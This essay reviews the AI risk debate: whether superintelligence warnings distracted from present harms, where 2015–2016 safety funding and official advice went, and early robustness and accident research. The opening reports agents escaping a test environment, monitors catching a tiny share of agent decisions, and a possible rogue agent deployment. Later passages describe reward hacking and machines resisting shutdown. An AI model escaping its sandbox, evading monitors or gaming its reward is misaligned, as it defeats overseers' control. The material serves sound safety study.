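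The evidence on the third step has a similar gap. In July, METR (2026) warned that agents might solve textbook training problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities had also become harder to measure. AI now does much of the work of designing new AI, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the important ideas came from AI.

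Nobody has taken the fourth step in full, because people still decide which models to train and how many chips to give them. But they can't watch everything current models do. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that a monitoring program blocked some 20,000 of them, or about 0.002 per cent. A second program flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those transcripts reach a person.

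Dietterich's confidence that resources are easy to limit has held up worst of anything in his essay. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment in July got out through a flaw in the software, without having to persuade anyone to help them.

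Companies are now discussing limits of the kind Dietterich wanted. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. He has proposed that each company stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but saw drawbacks in using loss as the limit. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's objections, companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, or spend the pause finding better ways to train the next model.

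## Did talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

Talk of superintelligence probably didn't distract the public from present harms, as far as anyone has tested. In experiments published in 2025, people who read headlines about AI destroying humanity stayed roughly as worried about its immediate harms as before. But critics also complained that such talk diverted research money and governments' time, and there is much less evidence on those claims.

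The complaint is both that talk of superintelligence takes something away from work on present harms and that superintelligence deserves it less. The critics need both claims, because a doctor who leaves a patient with a broken wrist to treat a heart attack hasn't been distracted. Surveys can test only the first claim.

### What the critics said in 2016 and 2017

GeekWire reported that Etzioni, in a 2016 TEDxSeattle talk, called doomsday headlines "distractions from the real concerns". Worry about jobs kept him awake at night. He expected AI to create work as well as destroy it, but he didn't know how long the new jobs would take to appear, or what would happen to people without technical training. He also feared autonomous weapons, and he and other researchers had written to President Obama to oppose them. He told Scientific American that AI might well doom humanity on a timescale of a thousand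 years, and that he objected only to letting that possibility distract people from jobs and weapons.

Others agreed with him, including Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted by Seth Baum in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016).

Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, of two universities in Gothenburg, Sweden, made the longer case against the warnings in *AI Dangers* (2017), an essay for Communications of the ACM. They wrote that the argument for existential risk rested on "mere logical possibility". Deep learning had succeeded at narrow tasks with plenty of labelled examples, and none of its programs repeatedly improved themselves. They judged the chance of superintelligence "exceedingly small", at least in the foreseeable future. They argued that scientists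 understand the mechanisms of climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the threat and plan a response, but that nobody could do this for superintelligence.

They saw automation as the "very real and substantive threat." They cited reports that up to half of jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden could disappear over the next few decades, and they thought accountants and medical and legal consultants were already at risk. They also expected AI to widen the wealth gap between the people who design and own it and everyone else. They hoped that people working in partnership with machines would help, but didn't think this would be enough without new public policy.

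These "present" dangers were largely forecasts too. The job losses would take decades, and Etzioni thought autonomous weapons were still some way off. Biased algorithms, which feature heavily in later versions of the complaint, are a better example of a harm that had already happened. So in 2017 the critics were mostly weighing one prediction against another, and the likelihood of each mattered a good deal.

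Olle Häggström, a Gothenburg mathematician whose book Dubhashi and Lappin had criticised alongside Bostrom's, challenged them on this. Häggström (2017) set out two hypotheses: that people could build superintelligence by 2100 if nothing stopped them, and that they couldn't. He saw no reason to assume either was true until someone disproved it. Dubhashi and Lappin wanted proof that superintelligence was achievable, but an opponent could equally demand proof that some obstacle made it unachievable. When Dubhashi compared the danger to a black hole appearing at the CERN particle collider, Häggström answered that physicists had published strong reasons to think that risk tiny, and that nobody had done the same for superintelligence.

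Dubhashi's argument has some merit, because nobody can work out the odds of every strange scenario before deciding what to study. But the leading AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought a catastrophe was far too likely to treat like the black hole. The technical half of the essay is also out of date. Dubhashi and Lappin described learning from unlabelled data as a major open problem, but language models now learn mostly that way.

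### What is supposed to run short

People who speak of distraction may have any of three worries in mind, and each needs different evidence.

| The worry | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Public attention is limited, so fear of superintelligence makes people care less about bias or lost jobs | Experiments in which reading about extinction lowers other concerns |
| Research money and talent are limited | Funders who cut grants for work on present harms to pay for work on superintelligence |
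| Frightened governments will block useful AI | Laws that politicians passed out of fear of superintelligence and that kept useful products from people |

### The survey experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw public attention away from AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

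Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote all the items, which came from real news, in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

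| Effect of the existential headlines on ratings of | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six figures for immediate harm are positive, when they should be negative if the headlines distracted people. Most of them are too small or uncertain to be strong evidence. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the striking results that so many tests will produce by chance. After the correction, only the two figures for existential harm and the +0.18 remain clearly different from zero.

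The −0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. After the correction, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In June, with more participants, the effect was gone. The result was probably a fluke, but it makes the paper's title a little too confident. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

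The experiments have other limits. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced them by politics and gender but didn't draw them at random from the population. By 2024 most had presumably seen years of alarming coverage, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. More importantly, participants could rate both dangers highly, while a newspaper editor with one front page has to choose between them.

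No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments yet. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still calls the question contested. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but not against effects on funding or regulation.

Other research also suggests that talk of extinction never held enough of the public's attention to crowd out much else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk moved them least in every demographic group, while jobs and children moved them most. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement that Horvitz and Hinton signed. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked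 to chatbots. Trippenbach and his colleagues are themselves worried about extinction, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because this is more likely to produce laws that reduce the larger risk. Their view is nearly the opposite of Etzioni's fear that talk of superintelligence would distract from present harms.

### Money and laws

Whether the warnings about superintelligence took money from work on present harms depends a lot on whether total funding is fixed. The two fields are commonly called *AI safety*, which mainly studies loss of control, and *AI ethics*, which studies harms such as bias, false information and lost privacy (Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on both, with $80 million for ethics and $20 million for safety. If the total is fixed and safety funding doubles to $40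 million, ethics funding drops to $60 million. But if alarm about superintelligence also makes funders take AI's effects more seriously and they raise the total to $150 million, ethics gets $110 million. Ethics loses money only if the total grows by less than safety funding does.

Häggström cites a comparison of several measures of attention and funding, which found that AI ethics gained substantially in 2023 after two open letters about AI's dangers made headlines. But GPT-4 also came out that spring and drew attention to everything about AI, so the gain can't be credited to the letters.

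Conference papers don't suggest that safety has crowded out ethics either. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both, although two of the conferences are devoted to ethics. They also found that 83 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. The two fields therefore don't seem to compete much for the same people. They may still compete for the same donors, but we would need grant data to tell.

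A different set of people worry about frightened governments. Etzioni often stressed that AI could save lives, and some of those lives would be lost if it were delayed. Häggström describes a camp of "accelerationists", among them the investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, who see overregulation as the main danger. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might hold back innovation, and signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. Fear of catastrophe neither blocked useful AI there nor stopped the state from addressing present harms, though other governments may have acted differently.

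### Do the two sets of problems overlap?

Some scholars think the debate rests on a bad division between near-term and long-term concerns. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was the wrong thing to focus on. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of issues are connected. They wrote that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could shape what happens later, and that those worried about the short term could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

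Present harms might also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that these harms can magnify other threats to humanity. For example, if automated feeds spread so many false reports that people stop believing health officials, a pandemic will be harder to contain, even if no one has lost control of an AI system.

Häggström's favourite example of overlap comes from Scott Alexander. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022, users had got round its safeguards and made it produce racist insults or drug recipes. Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI now and people who fear killer machines in 20 years should join forces, because both face the same problem: AI companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

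The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have also become confusing. Häggström points out that in 2020 a leading forecast put transformative AI about three decades away, and that by 2024 many experts estimated less than ten years. He proposed dropping the labels, since something called "long-term" may happen this decade. On some of these forecasts, the job losses that Dubhashi and Lappin described, spread over several decades, would now count as the more distant problem.

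The overlap is limited, however. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers and found 59 that seriously combined the two fields' problems, often by asking whose values a system should learn. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against errors and attacks, the topic of a fifth of the papers that ignore the other field. Robustness, Dietterich's favourite problem, is as near-term as any, but it belongs almost entirely to safety research.

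### The case that they are still rivals

Hoes and Gilardi's findings are compatible with the view that existential risk and present harms compete for attention. Citizens may be able to worry about both, but a minister has limited time and a law can cover only so much. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that monitors automated decisions. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies use a new tactic, advertising a much larger future harm so that discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the companies seem able to control the danger.

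Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of that year's statement on extinction, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

This argument is stronger than Etzioni's because it requires only a few officials to change what they work on. But the order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused the retreat, and companies had ordinary commercial reasons to resist the Act. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that telling politicians your product might be catastrophic is a risky way to avoid regulation. (Risto Uuk isn't neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute,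 which organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI development.) The argument also fits 2023 much better than 2014, because neither Hawking nor Bostrom had an AI product to protect.

Swoboda and his co-authors judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported", but they grant that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing racist material from a model's training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control, so a regulator who can enforce only one rule has to choose which problem to address. They also accept that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but they think this is natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than air pollution.

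AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a milder position than Kayser-Bril's article. It accepts that long-term risks are serious and objects only to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets while existing models already need governing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes much further and calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. That argument relies heavily on superintelligence being mere speculation, a claim that was easier to defend in 2017 than it is now. The concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on that claim, and Dietterich raised much the same concern in 2015.

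## Where did research money and official advice go afterwards?

In the two years after the warnings, official advice on AI dealt mostly with systems already in use or soon to be, and usually treated the danger from superintelligent machines as a smaller, longer-term concern. Research money was less one-sided, because the first large grant programme for AI safety, funded mostly by Musk, paid for work on both. At least one of the four researchers who had answered the warnings took part in nearly every project of the period, but there is much less evidence that they changed what governments and funders did.

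### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. In the open letter that followed, Russell and colleagues called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". AAAI's magazine printed the early signatories in order, with Russell first, Dietterich second, Horvitz third and Etzioni fifteenth. About a month before signing, Etzioni had written that AI wouldn't exterminate people. Brooks is not on the printed list. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by then, including Hawking, Musk and Bostrom.

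People who disagreed so sharply could sign the same letter because it doesn't mention superintelligence. Dietterich, who was thinking of self-driving cars, and Bostrom both wanted machines that do what people want. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, was unsure how far the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. If they did support it, Open Philanthropy reasoned, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without considering it, the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, which was also a reason to prepare. Signatures would have been a cause for concern under either interpretation, so the list is weak evidence of what researchers believed.

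The research agenda that accompanied the letter was more specific. Russell and colleagues gave roughly as much space to long-term research as to short-term. Economics, law and ethics come up mainly in the short-term half, but four technical headings appear in both. Russell and colleagues thanked Dietterich and Horvitz for their comments.

| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
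| Verification: did I build the system right? | Proving that an operating system cannot crash | Proving that a machine stays safe after it rewrites itself |
| Validity: did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again | A very capable machine that seizes control of its own reward signal |
| Security: can outsiders tamper with it? | Detecting intruders and malware | Containers for a system that may have the wrong goals |
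| Control: if I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing a car back to its driver | A machine that does not resist shutdown |

The vacuum cleaner shows why a proof of correctness isn't enough. Suppose the robot earns one point for each gram of dirt it collects. It scores 50 for picking up 50 grams, but it can then dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again to reach 100, then 150, and so on. The program meets its formal requirement, but the requirement is wrong because it rewards collecting dirt rather than having a clean floor.

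Verification becomes harder in the long-term half because of a limit in mathematical logic. A machine that designs its successor might try to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. But Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the obvious proof is impossible if the successor reasons in the same system. Russell and his co-authors wrote that nobody yet knew whether there was a way round this.

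In the section on control, they set out Bostrom's argument that a machine with almost any task has reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources. The respondents' own earlier work had not covered these instrumental goals. They also quoted the questions Horvitz had asked in 2014 when he proposed AI100, including what research might help people deal with "the rise of a dangerous superintelligence". They didn't claim that such a machine was likely, but argued that a modest research budget was justified for the same reason that people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. The text therefore kept the long-term item in full, and Dietterich and Horvitz were among the people who had commented on it.

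### Musk's ten million dollars

Soon after the conference, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Dietterich, Horvitz and Etzioni were three of those researchers, so his statement is direct evidence that their support helped bring in money. Their support probably wasn't decisive, because Musk was already alarmed and many other distinguished people had signed the letter.

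About 300 teams applied, requesting a total of nearly $100 million. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 and announced awards of about $7 million, although its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists the total as $6.5 million. Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes a further $1,186,000, meant for strong proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

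Neither funder published a breakdown of near-term and long-term work, and some projects would be hard to classify. A rough sorting of eight projects shows the range.

| Recipient | Purpose | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | A centre for research on AI strategy and policy | Long-term |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Simple models of machines that let people correct their goals | Long-term |
| Seth Baum | The steps by which people might build superintelligence, and how to make them safer | Long-term |
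| Paul Christiano | Systems that act as their human operator would have chosen | Both |
| Thomas Dietterich | Systems that notice when they are out of their depth | Mostly near-term |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | More reliable reasoning for machines such as self-driving cars | Near-term |
| Heather Roff | Keeping AI weapons under human control | Near-term |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Keeping AI's economic effects beneficial | Near-term |

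Bostrom's centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge, was to receive $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* that the centre would "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI". The programme clearly still covered superintelligence as well as reliability.

Of the four respondents, only Dietterich received a grant. The Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* gives the amount as $200,000. He planned to build systems that would rule out unsafe actions before looking for the most useful one, and that would ask people for help when something unexpected happened. Daniel Weld, Etzioni's co-author in 1994, also won a grant, to give planning programs some grasp of harm and of the side effects of their actions. Musk partly funded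 this work, which returned to the 1994 problem of the softbot that deletes the wrong files.

One of the grants was for studying how to divide such money. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people are better at answering questions close at hand, and that long-term problems can wait for later researchers, whereas near-term work "has to happen now if it is to happen at all". Both are good reasons to begin with near-term problems, but the second holds only if the later researchers have enough time, which Bostrom doubted.

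The programme's results were modest. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Many of the three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant. Counts of "reliability" projects may therefore overstate the turn to reliability, since some researchers may only have relabelled their work.

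The same update contains some of the best evidence of influence on public money. An official at the National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including similar language in a call for research proposals on "self-monitoring and self-assessing" intelligent systems. Dietterich had told GiveWell in 2014 that the NSF should eventually fund safety research, but the documented link is through Russell and the letter. Open Philanthropy also suspected a connection between the grants and a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that funded AI that can explain its decisions. It had no specific evidence for this, and the record shows only that one came after the other.

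### AI100 and the word "imminent"

Horvitz traces AI100 to the 2008–2009 panel, whose questions were too large for a single study. Stanford accepted his proposal in 2014, and the study's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-member panel that wrote it. Brooks and Etzioni were members, and Horvitz sat on the standing committee that oversaw the work. Three of the four respondents were involved, more than in any other official report of the time.

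The panel found no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. It added that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. This second point is close to Etzioni's argument that a dangerous machine would need a will of its own, and it has the same weakness, because a machine can also do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Bostrom had not claimed that superintelligence was imminent, so he could have agreed with the panel's first point and still wanted research to start at once.

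Most of the report was about everyday life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care, schools, policing and entertainment. The panel gave very little attention to Horvitz's 2014 questions about losing control of superintelligent machines. Of all the documents from this period, this one fits best with the idea that the respondents moved the subject toward the near term, though the choice of 2030 as a horizon explains much of that focus. This first panel looked only 14 years ahead, even though a study meant to last a century should be well suited to following a distant danger.

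Michael Littman, who had called the rise of the machines an unlikely future, chaired the second panel. Its 2021 report listed disinformation, discrimination and excessive faith in technical solutions among the most pressing dangers. The website of Horvitz's study announced the third report, for 2026, as an account of "how AI moved from research labs into schools, workplaces, and public life". The focus is again on systems in use, but by 2026 these included agents that could break out of their test environments, so this focus no longer excludes loss of control.

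### The White House and the Partnership on AI

The White House held four public meetings on AI between May and July 2016. Horvitz spoke about safety at the Pittsburgh meeting. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all four. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues and "definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence". But when they described their own work, they raised problems of control, transparency and bias, which more advanced systems would also have.

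In October the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report said general AI was probably at least decades away and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended that the government address existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones.

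This argument is better than saying the danger is far away, because it gives a reason why the date hardly matters yet. It works if the lessons from today's problems carry over to later ones. A hospital that learns to protect its software from intruders will probably need the same skills in 20 years. It is less clear that working on machines that accept correction can teach anyone to control one that resists it. If that problem needs decades of separate research, the right policy does depend on whether the fears are justified.

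The long-term item survived in a companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which has a short passage on machines that might repeatedly rewrite themselves. The planners wanted research on how to confine such a system during testing and how it could learn people's values. They also asked for "self-monitoring architectures" that would check a system's behaviour against its designers' original goals. A year earlier, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) had used the same term for a process that checks a system against "the core intentions of the designer".

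The planners may well have taken the idea from the essay, although similar wording doesn't prove it. If they did, they changed its purpose, since Dietterich and Horvitz had proposed the monitor as protection against ordinary programming errors, while the planners listed it among the safeguards for a machine that improves itself. The open letter's influence is easier to establish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the White House reports cited it.

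In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a body to recommend good practice in developing and using the technology. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind were its first co-chairs, and academics and non-profits joined the board the following year. Its founding principles call for AI that is robust, reliable and trustworthy and that "operates within secure constraints", but they don't mention superintelligence.

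Horvitz clearly influenced the organisation, because he helped to create it. It's harder to say that he steered it away from superintelligence, because five companies that sold AI products had their own reasons to discuss how to make them reliable, and no commercial reason to discuss whether their research might lead to human extinction.

### Dietterich's unknown unknowns

Dietterich made robustness the subject of his AAAI presidential address in February 2016. In the printed version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), he wrote that companies and governments wanted to use AI where mistakes could kill people or cause huge losses, such as in cars, surgery, share trading, the electricity grid and weapons. He thought the technology wasn't robust enough for any of these uses, and favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

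Dietterich divided the history of AI into three periods. Until the early 1980s, researchers studied problems in which a program had complete information, such as chess. They then learned to handle *known unknowns*, uncertainties that a program was built to represent, such as which disease is causing a fever. Dietterich thought the field was now entering the age of *unknown unknowns*, things nobody had thought to include in the program.

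He had met these in his own laboratory. His group had trained a vision system to recognise 54 kinds of freshwater insect, which biologists count to judge the health of streams. It did well on test pictures of those insects. But samples from a real stream also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the system labelled each of these as one of the 54 kinds. The researchers tried to make it reject pictures when it was unsure. It wrongly rejected more than 20 per cent of the known insects and accepted more than 20 per cent of the other objects, at the setting where the two error rates were equal.

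A separate program that detects anomalies did better, but not well enough to be practical. In a test with letters of the alphabet, the group trained the detector on A and B and then showed it the other letters. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the unfamiliar letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. A self-driving car with the same error rate would be safe but impractical, because it would stop for half of all ordinary objects.

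Other methods make a program more cautious when it plans. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The first is worth 10 on nine trips out of ten, but on the tenth it leads to an accident worth −50, so the average is 4. The second is always worth 3. A program that maximises the average takes the first route. Dietterich described another rule, *conditional value at risk*, which scores each route by the average of only its worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. By this rule the first route is worth −50 and the second 3, so the robot takes the second.

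The cautious rule also protects against errors in the program's probability estimates. Dietterich cited a proof that planning for the worst tenth of outcomes is equivalent to planning against an opponent who can multiply the probability of any course of events by up to ten. On the first route, such an opponent could make the one-in-ten accident certain, which again gives −50. The proof doesn't cover larger errors or accidents that nobody included in the calculation.

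Dietterich never mentioned superintelligence in the address, but part of it was close to Russell's argument about badly specified goals. He pointed out that a program searching for the best possible solution often ends up at the edge of what its model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong. He also repeated the example of the passenger who wants to reach the airport as soon as possible. He acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute, so this work was partly funded by a programme that Musk had helped to start because of his fears.

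### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers, most of them from Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which did a great deal to make safety a normal topic in machine learning. They defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios", meaning superintelligent agents with the wrong goals, to discuss accidents usefully. They illustrated their five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The problems overlap a good deal with the risks that Dietterich and Horvitz had listed eight months earlier.

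| Dietterich and Horvitz, October 2015 | Dietterich's address | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programming errors | Wrong or incomplete models of the world | *Distributional shift*: habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory. *Safe exploration*: while learning, the robot puts a wet mop in a socket |
| Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Not among the five |
| Orders that a machine takes too literally | Badly specified goals | *Side effects*: it knocks over a vase to save time. *Reward hacking*: it switches off its camera so that it sees no mess |
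| Handovers between people and machines | Mistakes by human operators | *Scalable oversight*, a related problem: it can't ask about every object it might throw away |
| Jobs and incomes | Not included | Not among the five |

Amodei and colleagues went further into the technical details than the essay had. One way to prevent side effects is to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, but the designer has to choose what to compare them with. Suppose a robot has to move a box, a vase stands in its path, and a person moves a chair while it works. If the robot loses a point for every difference from the starting position, moving the box and breaking the vase leaves it three points down, because the chair counts too. It can avoid losing one of those points by putting the chair back, which nobody wanted it to do.

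A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The chair would have moved anyway, so the robot loses no points for it, and would now lose one for putting it back. The robot loses one point for the box and can save one only by avoiding the vase. Weld and Etzioni had avoided this complication in 1994 by assuming that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The improved penalty is still flawed, because doing nothing isn't always harmless. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it on someone's foot.

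*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not seem to draw on Dietterich and Horvitz's October 2015 essay. Its review of earlier calls for safety research mentions the open letter, the accompanying research agenda, and Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, but not the essay. The paper is therefore more clearly linked to Etzioni's older work than to any of the answers to the 2014 warnings. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most previous discussion of safety risks "very hypothetical and speculative", which is hardly a fair description of the essay. The paper and the essay probably overlap because both groups of researchers noticed the same faults in the same systems.

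Amodei and his co-authors still touch on the long-term question. In one parenthesis in a long paper, they mention research on agents that might stop a person from shutting them down, and call it an interesting problem in its own right.

### Why researchers turned to reliability

Dario Amodei, the first author, explained his own reasons in Conn's podcast that August. He had worked on speech recognition, and had seen a system nearly match a person on clear American speech but do terribly with accents or background noise. At Google he had seen the company's photo software label pictures of black people as gorillas. He expected the stakes to rise as learning programs took control of physical things, such as the electricity supply to Google's data centres.

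These failures are probably the most important cause of the turn to reliability. They would have happened without Dietterich and Horvitz's essay or Hawking's warnings. Self-driving cars also encouraged work on reliability. Dietterich put them first among his high-stakes uses, and Russell's 2015 agenda called automated vehicles a test-bed for passing control between machines and people. A company that wants to sell such a car needs to know whether it will recognise a cyclist in the rain, whether or not the company accepts Bostrom's arguments.

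Researchers and funders also wanted solvable problems. Nobody in 2016 had a superintelligence to experiment on, but a student could test in an afternoon whether a simulated robot breaks a vase. Open Philanthropy valued the 2015 grants as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Academics need publishable results, so their funding was likely to go to problems with measurable answers, even when the donor cared most about the distant future.

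Bostrom's influence on the 2016 paper is better documented than that of the people who answered him. Amodei said that he had read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and found them thought-provoking. He decided that researchers should "for now" stick to systems like existing ones, partly because this would better prepare them for the later scenarios. He had also advised Open Philanthropy on the 2015 grants, and his co-author Paul Christiano had received one of them. The 2016 paper, the leading one on near-term accidents, was therefore also a first step on the long-term problem for at least some of its authors.
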